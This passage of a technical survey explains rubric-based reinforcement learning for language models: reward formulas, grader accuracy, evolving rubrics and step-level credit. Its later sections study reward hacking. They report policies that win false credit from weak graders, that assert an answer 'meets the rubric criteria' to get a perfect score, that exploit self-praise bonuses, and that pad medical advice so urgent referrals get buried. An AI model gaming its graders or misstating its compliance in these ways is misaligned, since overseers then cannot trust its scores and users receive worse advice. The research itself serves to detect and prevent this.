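On the last problem of IMO 2025, all the proofs scored 0 in every round. The search seems better at completing proofs than at finding an idea that the model lacks. On problem 2 of USAMO 2026, the search found a proof worth 6 points but submitted one worth 2. MiniMax reports that M3 preferred the weaker proof for its style. The training had tried to remove the influence of style from the reward, but style still affected M3's final choice. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that graders without a reference solution can be hacked without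 any training, in competition mathematics and in code, when a grader simply picks the best of many answers. A larger search is more likely to find a correct proof, but also a wrong one that the grader scores highly.

### The cost of a strict grader

MiniMax argues that false positives are worse than false negatives, because the policy learns to reproduce a flawed proof that scores well, whereas rejecting a sound proof usually just loses one attempt among many. This argument is reasonable when rewards are all or nothing. If the other attempts also get 0, the policy learns nothing from the group.

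Partial credit makes a wrong rejection more harmful. Suppose three attempts stop at a useful lemma and get 3 points each, and a fourth is a complete proof. One of the three graders reports a nonexistent flaw in the proof and gives it 0, which becomes its reward because the lowest score is used. The rewards are 3, 3, 3 and 0, and the complete proof's advantage is −1.73, the lowest possible value in a group of four. Training would push the policy away from its only correct proof. This should be rare with strong graders, but taking the lowest of three scores makes it more common.

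MiniMax reports that the method also noticeably slows training, since every proof that passes the fixed rules needs a rewrite and three marks from leading models. Using these graders only occasionally might not be enough. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty grader with a perfect one, using the perfect one every ten steps was enough to make performance rise after a delay instead of plateauing. Preventing collapse took a perfect grader every two steps, and even then the model kept writing the trigger word.

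The policy also adapts to a strict grader. MiniMax's reviewers found that M3's solutions to problems 1, 4 and 5 of IMO 2025 were fully correct but relied on long case-by-case checks instead of the problem's main idea. For problem 1, which is about covering a triangle of points with lines, M3 lists pairs of points with their slopes to rule out one small case. MiniMax attributes this style to the strict reward, which favours whatever argument is easiest to defend. In a simpler example from Egashira and colleagues, the grader wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, and the model learned to avoid that format and then kept improving.

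Defensive writing is a much smaller problem than bluffing, because tedium doesn't make a proof invalid. But a policy that avoids whatever strict graders tend to reject may also avoid unusual methods, which matter more on unsolved problems.

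## Building rubrics for open-ended research questions

A marking scheme for a proof can follow the steps of a known solution. Most research questions have no known solution, so the rubric writer has to work out what any good answer would contain. For a literature synthesis, the criteria might include the findings and gaps in the evidence that an answer should report. For a research plan, they might include controls, measurements and rival explanations. For an explanation of a result, they might include the conclusion and each reason behind it.

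### The reward formula

A program combines the grader's judgments on the criteria into one score:

score = Σ w_k J_k / (sum of the positive weights)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k and J_k is the grader's judgment of it. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) used this version in *DR Tulu* to train an open model that searches the web and scientific papers and then writes a report with citations. Their grader gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion. A criterion with a negative weight describes a mistake, so an answer that makes the mistake loses points.

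Suppose the question is how to find out whether hydrogen is making a new alloy crack, and two plans get these judgments:

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests identical samples with and without hydrogen under the same load | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Measures how much hydrogen the samples contain | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Tests at least one rival explanation, such as corrosion | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
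| Cites a source for the chosen load and hydrogen levels | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Treats cracks along the grain boundaries as proof of hydrogen damage | −4 | 0 | 1 |

The positive weights add up to 14. Plan A scores (5 + 4 + 1.5) / 14 = 0.75, and plan B scores (4 + 3 + 2 − 4) / 14 = 0.36. A plan that made the mistake and met none of the positive criteria would score −0.29. Negative scores occur in practice. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, one search agent that Shao, Asai and colleagues tested averaged −13 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

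Some developers avoid negative weights by giving points for avoiding a mistake instead of subtracting points for making it. If the last criterion became "does not treat cracks along the grain boundaries as proof", with a weight of +4, plan A would score 14.5 / 18 = 0.81 and plan B 9 / 18 = 0.5. An empty plan would get 4 / 18 = 0.22 because it doesn't make the mistake. Both wordings train the policy in the same way if the grader judges them equally well, because every new score is the old one multiplied by 14/18 with 4/18 added, and GRPO's advantages don't change when all the scores for a question change in this way. The wordings are no longer equivalent if the developer raises negative scores to 0, because a plan whose mistake makes its score negative then gets the same reward as an empty plan.

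### Rubrics as Rewards

An influential early method for training on such scores comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions from existing datasets that supply a reference answer for each one. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones, with the reference answers in view. Each rubric has 7.5 criteria on average, in four classes:

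- Essential criteria (weight 1.0) cover facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid.
- Important criteria (0.7) cover key reasoning and completeness.
- Optional criteria (0.3) cover helpful extras.
- Pitfall criteria (0.9) cover common mistakes, reworded as things to avoid.

One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. Its reference answer is a single sentence saying that ethanol is the better solvent. The rubric has seven criteria, so o3-mini must have supplied most of them from the question and its own knowledge. Two are essential (the right solvent, and an explanation in terms of polarity), three are important, one is optional and one is a pitfall. The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that named the wrong solvent but satisfied the other six would score 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81. A real grader would probably mark it down on some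 of those six as well, but the weighted sum doesn't cap the score of an answer that fails an essential criterion, as marking schemes for proofs do.

The pitfall in this rubric also shows how easy it is to get a sign wrong. As printed, the criterion requires the answer *not* to make a certain assumption about ionic compounds, and its weight is −1. Read literally, this takes a point from an answer that avoids the mistake. Gunjal and colleagues say they worded pitfalls positively for training, so the error may be only in the printed sample.

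"Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO with 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In the main comparison, training on rubrics raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to training on a plain 1-to-10 rating. The relative gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to exploit its grading habits would have kept that advantage in the test. The GPQA gain is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have an answer key.

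The best results came from a variant in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle, and their other tests also suggest that the weights matter little. A policy trained on complete rubrics scored 37.2% on 1,000 held-out HealthBench questions. Removing the pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%, removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The researchers suspect that the pitfall criteria had no effect because the model writing them has to guess which mistakes the policy will make.

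Another experiment shows how much of the gain comes from the rubric and how much from the reference answer. All the policies were trained on HealthBench questions, and only the reward differed.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
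| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Of the 12 points between the first row and the last, 7.8 come from the reference answer alone and 4.2 from turning it into criteria. The model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians', which is encouraging for developers who can't hire physicians. But only the approaches in the first and third rows can be used for a research question that nobody has answered.

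### Searching before writing the criteria

Criteria that a model writes from memory can cover only what it learned in training. Shao, Asai and colleagues therefore searched the web for each question and gave the results to GPT-4.1, which wrote the criteria. To test whether this helped, they trained the same starting model for 500 steps with different kinds of criteria. Its average score over four benchmarks was 54.7 before this training, 54.8 after training with one general instruction for every question, 55.6 with criteria from memory and 56.7 with criteria based on a search.

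Nearly all of the last gain came from one benchmark of scientific literature questions, which also scores citations. The score there rose from 73.4 to 82.8, while scores on the other three benchmarks hardly changed or fell slightly. These runs trained only on scientific questions, so the result supports using search for those questions but provides little evidence about other kinds.

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, treat writing a rubric as a research project. For each question, an agent runs several rounds of searches, each building on earlier findings, to learn what an answer would have to get right rather than to find the answer itself. The model then splits its notes into single yes-or-no checks, such as whether a response covers at least two efficient versions of a certain algorithm. Every check has the same weight, so the score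 is the share of checks that the response passes. A topic with more checks therefore counts for more, whether or not anyone intended that. If ten of 24 checks concern dosage, dosage determines about 42% of the reward.

Mei and colleagues trained copies of one 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions per round and changed only who wrote the criteria. The table shows scores on GPQA and ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions whose answers graders score against criteria.

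| Who wrote the criteria | ResearchQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 69.9 | 50.8 |
| The training datasets' own rubrics | 73.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5, after searching | 73.7 | 54.0 |
| Gemini, after searching | 71.7 | 57.3 |
| The policy itself, third round | 72.4 | 55.8 |

All four rubric sources helped, and the differences between them were small. GPT-5's rubrics had 24 criteria of about five words each, while the datasets' own had nine of about 27 words, yet the two sets' scores were within half a point of each other on both tests. This suggests that having specific criteria matters more than how they are written.

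When the policy writes its own criteria, training doesn't need a stronger model, but repeated rounds can make the policy worse. Mei and colleagues deliberately continued training a 30-billion-parameter model past the point where they would normally stop. By the fourth round, its average score on research tasks had fallen from 51.3 to 22.7. One warning sign appeared in the third round, when the share of answers scoring 0 or nearly 1 jumped from 5% to 20%. They recommend stopping when this share exceeds both 15% and twice its previous value.

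### Changing the criteria during training

Fixed criteria also lose their value as the policy improves. Once every answer to a question satisfies a criterion, it adds the same amount to every score and GRPO ignores it. DR Tulu's method, called evolving rubrics, adds new criteria as training goes on:

1. The policy writes several reports on the same question, each after its own searches.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the search results and the current criteria. It proposes new criteria for strengths that the rubric doesn't yet reward, and negative criteria for bad habits such as copying long passages from a source.
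3. GPT-4.1-mini grades every report on every criterion.
4. The program deletes added criteria on which all the reports scored the same, and keeps a limited number of the others, choosing those with the widest spread of scores.

The original search-based criteria stay in place throughout. This matters because the fourth step can't distinguish a criterion that every report satisfies from one that no report satisfies. If none of the plans for the alloy included samples without hydrogen, the fourth step would drop a new criterion requiring them, even though it might be the most important one. GRPO couldn't have learned from that criterion yet, but it would have been useful later, once a plan in the group included those samples.

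Evolving the criteria improved the average score by up to 2 points over keeping the initial ones, and the gap widened as training continued. The whole reinforcement-learning stage raised the average from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the gain came from the rest of the method. In another test, Qwen3-8B, the small model from which DR Tulu started, wrote the criteria and graded answers against them. After 1,000 steps, the policy gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when the GPT models did this work, so the method doesn't depend on a much stronger grader.

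*MetaRubric*, by Fan and Yoon (2026), keeps the same criteria but changes their wording and weights to match the policy's errors. It deals with medical questions instead of research questions. Physicians wrote the starting criteria for its HealthBench experiments, while for the others the researchers used a fixed template or a generation procedure. Each criterion belongs to a severity class, from "nice to have" to "contraindication", and criteria of the same kind share an adjustment τ. After each stage of training, the program updates it:

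τ ← τ + η × (the group's error rate − the average error rate)

A criterion's weight is its class's base weight multiplied by e^τ, where τ is an adjustment for the criterion's group. Suppose the policy misses 70% of the criteria in one group and 40% on average, and the step size η is 0.5. Then τ rises by 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.15, and the weights in that group rise by 16%. Limits on τ stop a "nice to have" criterion from outweighing a "must have" one. A model also rewrites vague criteria, and a rewrite is kept only if it brings the grader closer to a reference panel on held-out answers and preserves the original requirement.

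With a rubric revised during training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the hardest HealthBench questions rose from 8.83 to 13.02, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO on a fixed rubric. But when Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on the final rubric, it scored only 9.04. They conclude that the sequence of changes matters as well as the finished rubric. That is plausible, since late criteria target mistakes that a new model may not yet be good enough to make. However, each run used a single random seed, and revising the rubric helped no more than a small change to the training formula did. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, scored 13.28 on the same test.

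### Credit for each step of a search

All these methods score only the finished report, so GRPO gives every search behind a good report the same advantage, including the useless ones. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the rubric to score the steps. Whenever the agent opens a web page, a language model checks whether the page adds support for each criterion beyond what earlier pages provided. It gives 0 for nothing new, 0.2 for partial support and 0.5 for high-value evidence. A search gets the credit of the pages it led to, plus 0.1 for each criterion that the summary of an unopened result supports. No step can get more than 1.

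Suppose an agent working on the alloy question runs one search and opens two of the results. The first page explains a reliable way to measure hydrogen in metal (0.5) and briefly mentions testing samples without hydrogen (0.2), so opening it earns 0.7. The second page explains the same measurement, which earns nothing the second time, and briefly mentions a corrosion test (0.2). The search earns 1.0, which is the 0.9 from the two pages plus 0.1 because the summary of a third result mentions typical hydrogen levels.

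The program then compares each step's credit with the average over all the research steps in the group and adds the result to the usual advantage. With the same starting model and training data, this raised the average over four benchmarks from 58.2 to 61.7. On one of the four, which uses expert-written criteria, the score rose from 46.8 to 50.3. Scoring pages in isolation, instead of checking each one against the earlier ones, lowered the average on three of the benchmarks by 3.0 points. With at most eight research steps, the agent's reports also scored higher than those of the ordinary GRPO agent at any limit.

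This kind of credit can only reward evidence that the criteria cover. If a page suggests a cause of cracking that nobody had considered and no criterion covers, opening the page earns no credit, and training makes similar steps less likely.

Scores depend on the search tools used, so they are hard to compare across projects. Shao, Asai and colleagues reported 75.7 for DR Tulu on ResearchQA. Zhu and colleagues measured 72.9 for the same model with their own tools, and Mei and colleagues measured 67.1 with a simulated search engine. Comparisons within each project are more reliable.

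### Research plans from published papers

A published paper describes a problem that researchers faced and a solution that passed review, so it can supply both a question and its criteria. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* to train a model that writes research plans. For the machine-learning part of the data, they started with 6,872 conference papers. They used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to draft up to three research goals from each paper, with 15 criteria per goal, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to cut each list to ten and choose the best goal.

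One goal is to improve the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools. Some criteria repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation. Others describe features that the goal doesn't mention, such as learning by trial and error and deciding when to stop revising. The unstated criteria are the more interesting test, because the policy has to include these features without being told to. But they come from the paper's own solution, so a plan that solves the problem differently can lose points.

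The grader is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. For each criterion, it also checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and avoiding unnecessary cost. A criterion counts only if the plan breaks none of the guidelines. The reward is the share of the ten criteria that count, minus 1 if the plan runs over 750 words or has the wrong format. In tests with a smaller policy, removing either the specific criteria or the guidelines lowered the final score, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4, from 29.7% to about 20%.

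Goel and colleagues then recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare the model's plans for 100 goals before and after training. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes per judgment.

| Question | Judgments that favoured the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
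| Which plan is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which plan would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which plan is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which plan is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 on a 10-point scale. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that rubric training improves research answers, because the judges were people who had no part in the reward. The experts also rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

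All three experts preferred the same plan for only 33 of the 100 goals, and for 31 of those they chose the trained model's plan. This is roughly the result expected if each expert had independently chosen the trained model's plan 70% of the time, whatever the goal. The experts clearly preferred the trained model's plans overall, but the study provides little evidence about which particular plans improved. A panel of three language models agreed with the experts only weakly (a kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement), and the results for medicine and other sciences come only from such a panel.

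### Who wrote the criteria and who judged the results

| Project | Who wrote the criteria | Who judged the results | Part played by human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards | GPT-4o and o3-mini, from reference answers | GPT-4o-mini; an answer key for GPQA | Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria |
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1, from searches and the policy's reports | Each benchmark's own scoring procedure | People wrote or checked the benchmarks' criteria; medical experts helped write a genetics test |
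| Deep Research as Rubric | GPT-5, Gemini or the policy, after searching | Six benchmarks, including multiple-choice tests | Only through the benchmarks |
| MetaRubric | Physicians for HealthBench, a template or generated criteria elsewhere; models revised them | GPT-5.5; an answer key for one medical test | Physicians wrote some of the starting criteria |
| Dr.Credit | An existing dataset of evidence-based rubrics | Four benchmarks | Experts wrote the criteria of one benchmark |
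| Research plans | Llama 4 Maverick, from papers | 25 experts for machine learning; three language models for all fields | Compared plans and rated criteria |

DR Tulu's genetics test has 47 questions about gene variants that cause rare diseases. It measures how many of the experts' facts a report contains and whether the cited passages support its claims. DR Tulu was competitive on the use of evidence, but systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini found more of the facts.

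### What a criterion can test

A criterion works best when the grader can settle it by pointing to a passage. It's easy to check, for instance, whether a plan includes samples without hydrogen. Specific details are almost as easy to check if the criterion says what counts, such as a named method or a range of values. But a model that writes very specific criteria can get them wrong. In one rubric that Mei and colleagues print, about whether artificial turf damages the lungs, the policy's own criteria require a particular yearly decline in athletes' lung function, to three decimal places, so if that number is wrong, an answer with the right one loses credit.

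A grader can also check whether a cited source supports a claim, but only if it sees the relevant passage. DR Tulu cites the passage that supports each claim, whereas many commercial systems give only a link. The quality of the cited study needs a separate criterion.

It's much harder to write a criterion for novelty. A rubric based on a reference answer, a search or a published paper describes what people already know, so an original answer scores well only to the extent that it resembles existing work. The grader would also need to know the whole literature to recognise a new idea. Goel and colleagues leave judgments of novelty and value to the researchers who set the goals.

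Judging whether an idea would work is harder still. Goel and colleagues' experts predicted that the trained model's plans would lead to better results, but nobody carried out the plans. The training grader misjudged even feasibility, which a reader can partly assess from the written plan. As training continued, its marks for economy of cost and effort rose while Claude Sonnet 4's fell, and the experts thought the trained model's plans were less feasible than the original's. For the alloy, a criterion can reward a plan for including a corrosion test, but only running the test can show whether corrosion is the cause.

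## False credit and missing criteria in rubric training

A policy that trains on rubric scores can raise them in two ways without writing better answers. The grader may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, which is false credit. Or the answer may meet the criteria and still be poor in ways that none of them cover, which is a problem of rubric coverage. In May 2026, researchers at Scale AI published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues), which measures the two problems separately.

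### Two training graders and a reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 science questions, each with its own weighted criteria. They trained twice on each subject and changed only the grader, using GPT-4o-mini in one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, in the other.

A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged the policy's answers on the same criteria. The panel took no part in training, so the policy couldn't adapt to it. Before training, the researchers compared each grader's verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 questions per subject.

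| Grader | Subject | Agrees with the panel | Credits a criterion the panel rejects | Rejects a criterion the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

All the percentages are shares of all the criteria judged.

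### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the current policy answered the same 300 test questions in its subject. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the training grader credited at this checkpoint but not at the one before. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

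Take the question about hydrogen and the cracking alloy from the previous section. Suppose that at step 100 the training grader credits only the hydrogen measurement. At step 125 it also credits the comparison of identical samples (weight 5), the test of a rival explanation (3) and the cited source (2), so the new credits weigh 10. All three panel members reject the rival explanation, and two of them reject the citation. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. One panel member accepted the citation, so it doesn't count as a false credit. With a majority rule, the rate would be 50%. (The real calculation pools the criteria of all 300 questions.)

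| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the policy's apparent recent gains were false credit. This share also rose for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting near 39% and increasing by about 25 points.

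Part of the rise in the share of false credits could happen without the policy exploiting the grader. Once the policy has learned the easy criteria, it has fewer real gains left to make, while the grader's random errors keep producing new credits. The scores on HealthBench's physician-written criteria are better evidence of harm. With the weak grader, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450 while its training score kept rising. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.316.

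### Three kinds of false credit

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the criterion and the explanations of both sides and had it write one sentence on why the training grader went wrong. They sorted the sentences into three kinds, illustrated here with invented plans for the alloy question:

- The answer meets half of a compound criterion (36.0% of cases). The criterion asks for tests with and without hydrogen *under the same load*. The plan includes both tests but never mentions the load.
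- The grader treats something unstated as stated (34.6%). The criterion asks the plan to explain why all the samples need the same heat treatment. The plan says they will get it but gives no reason, and the grader, which knows the reason, fills it in.
- The answer matches the criterion only loosely (29.4%). The criterion asks for the amount of hydrogen in the metal. The plan measures the hydrogen pressure in the test chamber.

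Proof graders also credit missing work when they accept "it can be shown" in place of a step they could supply themselves. Unclear instructions don't explain why graders credit partly met criteria, because the grading prompt already told the grader to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds appeared in nearly the same proportions for both. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect general weaknesses of checking answers against rubrics. That is plausible, but a language model sorted the errors, and such broad categories could hide differences between the graders.

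### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Having three leading models judge every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no outside grader. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of the 300 questions. They then calculated how probable each answer is under the policy with the rubric in view, and how probable the same answer is without it. The *self-internalization gap* is the average difference per token:

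gap = log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, a gap of −0.3. If training teaches the policy to write such answers without seeing the rubric, the second number might rise to −0.7, shrinking the gap to −0.1. A gap of 0 would mean that seeing the rubric no longer changes what the policy writes.

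In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap shrank until partway through training, then levelled off or widened. In every run, the gap was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's best score, whereas the training grader's score was highest at or next to the last checkpoint. The gap is a decent guide to when to stop training. In the medical runs with the weak grader, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% of panel score, while stopping where the training score peaked lost 0.45% to 1.81%, which is also not large.

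The signal works because the policy answers well when it can see the rubric. The panel gave even the untrained model 0.75 on the medical questions when the model could see the criteria, about twice the highest score the policy reached without them in the weak-grader run. Many criteria include the fact required in the answer, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, so the rubric contains much of the answer.

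For the same reason, the gap measures only how close the policy has come to writing answers that fit the rubric, not whether the rubric is any good. With the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, but those runs had a different problem, described below.

### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A policy can also earn false credit by describing the answer it should have written. In *OPD Before RL* (October 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues compared two ways of preparing a model for rubric training. In the first, the model imitates finished answers by a larger model that could see the rubric. In the second, the model writes its own answers, and the larger model, which can again see the rubric, supplies its probabilities for each next token. Both models then trained on rubric scores from Qwen3-32B.

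One question asks for a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each possible state of a physical system, for particles that must stay a minimum distance apart. In the printed passage from its answer, the first model claims that the derivation is complete, that the answer is at least 7,000 words long, and that it "meets the rubric criteria". The grader gave this answer a perfect 1.0. The second model wrote down the formula with the distance condition and scored 0.648.

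After 600 steps of rubric training, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers and 1.7% of the second's. The researchers then had the same grader re-mark the flagged answers, with an instruction not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

More than half of the first model's score therefore depended on claims that the grader discounted once it was given one more instruction. But the instruction was only tested after training. If it were part of the reward, the policy might learn to make claims that the instruction doesn't cover.

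For their final comparison, they used a stricter procedure in which GPT-4o-mini had to quote supporting text for every criterion about content, and they checked that the quotations appeared in the answer. With it, the two 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.815 and 0.829 on the same set of science questions. The first model's empty claims may have been confined to some runs or checkpoints, or GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader in the Scale AI study, may have accepted quotations that don't support the criterion.

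The first model probably picked up the habit during the imitation stage, because the answers it copied were written to satisfy a rubric. Policies can also develop it without such examples. In their June 2026 reproduction study, Wang and colleagues planted bonuses in a grader's scores, and the bonus for self-praise did the most damage.

| Grader used in training | HealthBench | Instruction-following test |
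|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Qwen3-4B) | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| No planted bonus | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

On the instruction-following task, the policy began to exploit the self-praise bonus only around step 478, later than in any other run, so the exploit would not have appeared in a shorter run. A general test wouldn't have revealed it either. On Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares chat answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the untrained model 10.3.

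### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

GPT-OSS-120B removed most of the false credit in the Scale AI study, but the policy trained with it beat the untrained model only when judged by the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the policy's answers to 500 medical questions before and after training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

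The same judges graded both times, so the reversal comes from the criteria they were given. Without the rubric, they rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain the pattern fairly well. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a warning or a clear layout, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require errors or unwanted content to be absent carried 8.6%. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety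 disclaimers, which are about the easiest thing to add, improved the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more factual claims, including more wrong ones. Meeting more of the "present" criteria was correlated with more wrong claims but not with a higher share of wrong claims, so the policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to test this explanation.

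The 78.4% also depends on the judges' instructions, which were to look for padding and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it almost describes the trained policy's typical failure. If the judges had only been asked which answer was better, the majority might have been smaller. The drop in factual correctness is harder to explain by the instructions.

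### Higher scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found a similar reversal with a different policy, Qwen3-4B, and different judges. It scores medical answers in two ways. Coverage, which resembles what training rewards, is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians. These test whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, such as stating clearly that someone needs emergency care.

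Rubric training raised the coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1, while the appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

The researchers then showed that the incentive exists before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the training reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while a paraphrase that kept the meaning moved it by about 1 point. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and adding a needless high-risk test barely changed it. An answer that drops its key recommendation but mentions one more relevant item therefore scores much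 higher.

They blame the weighted sum. If a rubric has 30 criteria of equal weight, missing the emergency referral costs 1/30 of the reward, and a reminder to drink water earns it back. Mahmoud and colleagues instead blame what the rubrics leave out. To decide between these explanations, the researchers kept the criteria word for word and changed other parts of the training:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage score |
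|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing how the criteria combine recovered up to 10.7 of the 28.1 points lost, and nothing else in the table helped much. The overall rating was also the best variant in "Rubrics as Rewards" by Gunjal and colleagues. But well over half of the loss remains, so both explanations could be partly right.

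The most awkward result for rubric training came from training the model only to imitate good answers from the same rubric dataset, with no reward. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and on the usual HealthBench score it slightly beat every model trained on rubric rewards. But imitation lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 12 points on GPQA, a very hard science test.

### Making criteria stand or fall together

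The fix in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is a protocol-level rubric. Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a question into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, then rewrites each group as one paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause naming something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. Each group receives either its full weight or no credit.

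Suppose we split the alloy rubric into two groups. The first contains the identical samples (weight 5), the hydrogen measurement (4) and not treating cracks along the grain boundaries as proof (4). The second contains the rival explanation (3) and the citation (2). Plan A from the previous section satisfies all of the first group but only part of the second. Plan B satisfies the second group, but it lacks the hydrogen-free samples and treats the cracks as proof.

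| Plan | Weighted sum | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| A: good experiment, no citation | 14.5 / 18 = 0.81 | 13 / 18 = 0.72 |
| B: poor experiment, well cited | 9 / 18 = 0.50 | 5 / 18 = 0.28 |
| Empty plan | 4 / 18 = 0.22 | 0 |

Plan B can no longer earn points for measuring hydrogen in an experiment without a control, and the empty plan no longer earns points for avoiding a mistake.

Training on protocol-level rubrics raised the 4-billion-parameter model's appropriateness score to 36.8, compared with 26.0 when trained on the weighted sum. Its coverage score rose to 35.0. The 8-billion-parameter model's appropriateness score rose from 29.5 to 45.8. The smaller model remained well below the untrained model's appropriateness score of 54.1, partly because group scores are still added together, so extra material for one group can make up for failing another. Its answers were still about three times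 as long as the untrained model's.

Grouping also gives up some partial credit. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, the answers within about two thirds of the sets that GRPO compares got identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from those sets. Each group also works like a compound criterion, the kind on which the training graders in the Scale AI study most often gave false credit. Splitting criteria into small parts makes them easier to check but lets easy parts make up for missing hard ones. The grouping study didn't measure how often the grader passed a group that was only partly satisfied.

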